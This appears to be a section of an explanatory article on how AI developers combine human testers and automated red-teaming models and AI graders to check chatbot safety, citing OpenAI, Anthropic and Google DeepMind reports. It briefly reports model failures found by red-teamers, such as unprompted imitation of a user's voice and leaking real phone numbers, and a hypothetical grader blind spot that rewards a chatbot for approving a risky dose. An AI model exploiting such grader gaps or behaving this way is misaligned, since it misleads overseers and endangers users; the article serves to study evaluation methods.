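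People are still better at noticing failures that nobody has defined. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A program rewarded for producing offensive text would not have been rewarded for reporting this. Perez and colleagues' automated tester got the chatbot to give out real phone numbers, including a suicide hotline in the wrong context, but only after the researchers had thought of phone numbers and written a program to detect them.

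GPT‑Red complicates this division slightly, because an early version discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but it caused a failure that OpenAI had already defined, whereas the voice imitation was a new kind of failure.

### When one grader judges everything

An AI grader can read millions of replies overnight without getting tired or distressed. It applies one interpretation of the rules, so a developer avoids much of the disagreement between labellers. If that interpretation is wrong, the developer can correct it once. Mu and colleagues found that a better instruction to the grader took effect on all the data immediately.

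The same uniformity makes a mistake more harmful while it lasts. Suppose the grader misses every case in which the user cites a neighbour who is a nurse. The chatbot then gets no penalty for approving half a dose in those conversations, and the helpfulness score may reward it for doing so. If three in ten human labellers missed these cases, the other seven would still mark the violation, and the reward model would learn that the reply was probably wrong.

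The grader is also likely to resemble the model it judges. Mu and colleagues built both their grader and their chatbot from OpenAI models. If a chatbot accepts the nurse's story, the grader used to train it may accept the story too, and an automated tester built from a similar model may never generate it. Perez and colleagues warned that bias in the training data limits both the tester and the classifier. Mu and colleagues warned that shifting feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases, and suggested using human data as well.

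Human testers also share blind spots, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did about malicious code. Using both people and AI systems helps because they are less likely to miss the same problems.

A test can miss an error that it shares with the grader used in training. Mu and colleagues used related graders for training and for some of their tests, acknowledged the risk of correlated errors, and added human judges and other companies' software as a check. OpenAI took a similar precaution with the automated attackers it used on GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This is the automated equivalent of having a second group of people probe the model. Astra's high refusal rates suggest that it had learned to resist more than one attacker's methods, though two language-model attackers may still miss the same things.

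### What people still do in 2026

People decide what the model should do. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first constitution's 16 principles in a way they called ad hoc, and thought a larger group should redevelop them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy. None of these methods can determine whether a chatbot should calculate the return on a user's savings.

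People also check the automated graders. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), automated tests scored the model 3.1 percentage points worse than its predecessor on safety with images. Staff reviewed the flagged replies across the tests that had got worse and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Without that review, Google might have trained the model to fix a problem it mostly didn't have. This kind of checking can require specialists. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relied on automated judges, but says that human judges would have been preferable and that for some goals only an expert could tell whether a reply was harmful.

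Developers' published results now come largely from automated tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August 2026, states that its safety results come from automated evaluations and not from human evaluation or red-teaming. In June 2026, Anthropic used an automated assessment to report how often Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved. OpenAI used attacker models to write the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra.

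Human probing continues alongside these tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used specialist teams from outside the model's development group and had them look for a wider range of problems than before. Google has also said that outside raters probe the Gemini app for unknown issues, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers as it builds stronger versions of GPT‑Red.

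Some of the work that people still do doesn't require experts. Meta's Cannes project used contractors in 2026 for a job that a program could do much faster, and OpenAI was still hiring people for Project Lily when Cox reported on it that September. Google still lists human preference data and "human and critic feedback" as part of Gemini 3 Pro's training.

Project Lily suggests that OpenAI hires people partly to judge subjective qualities. Its contractors assess qualities such as warmth, which are the kind Mu and colleagues had expected their method to struggle with. They proposed using AI graders for explicit rules and human labels for subjective qualities. The ban on contractors using AI also makes most sense if OpenAI is paying for judgement that its models can't yet supply.
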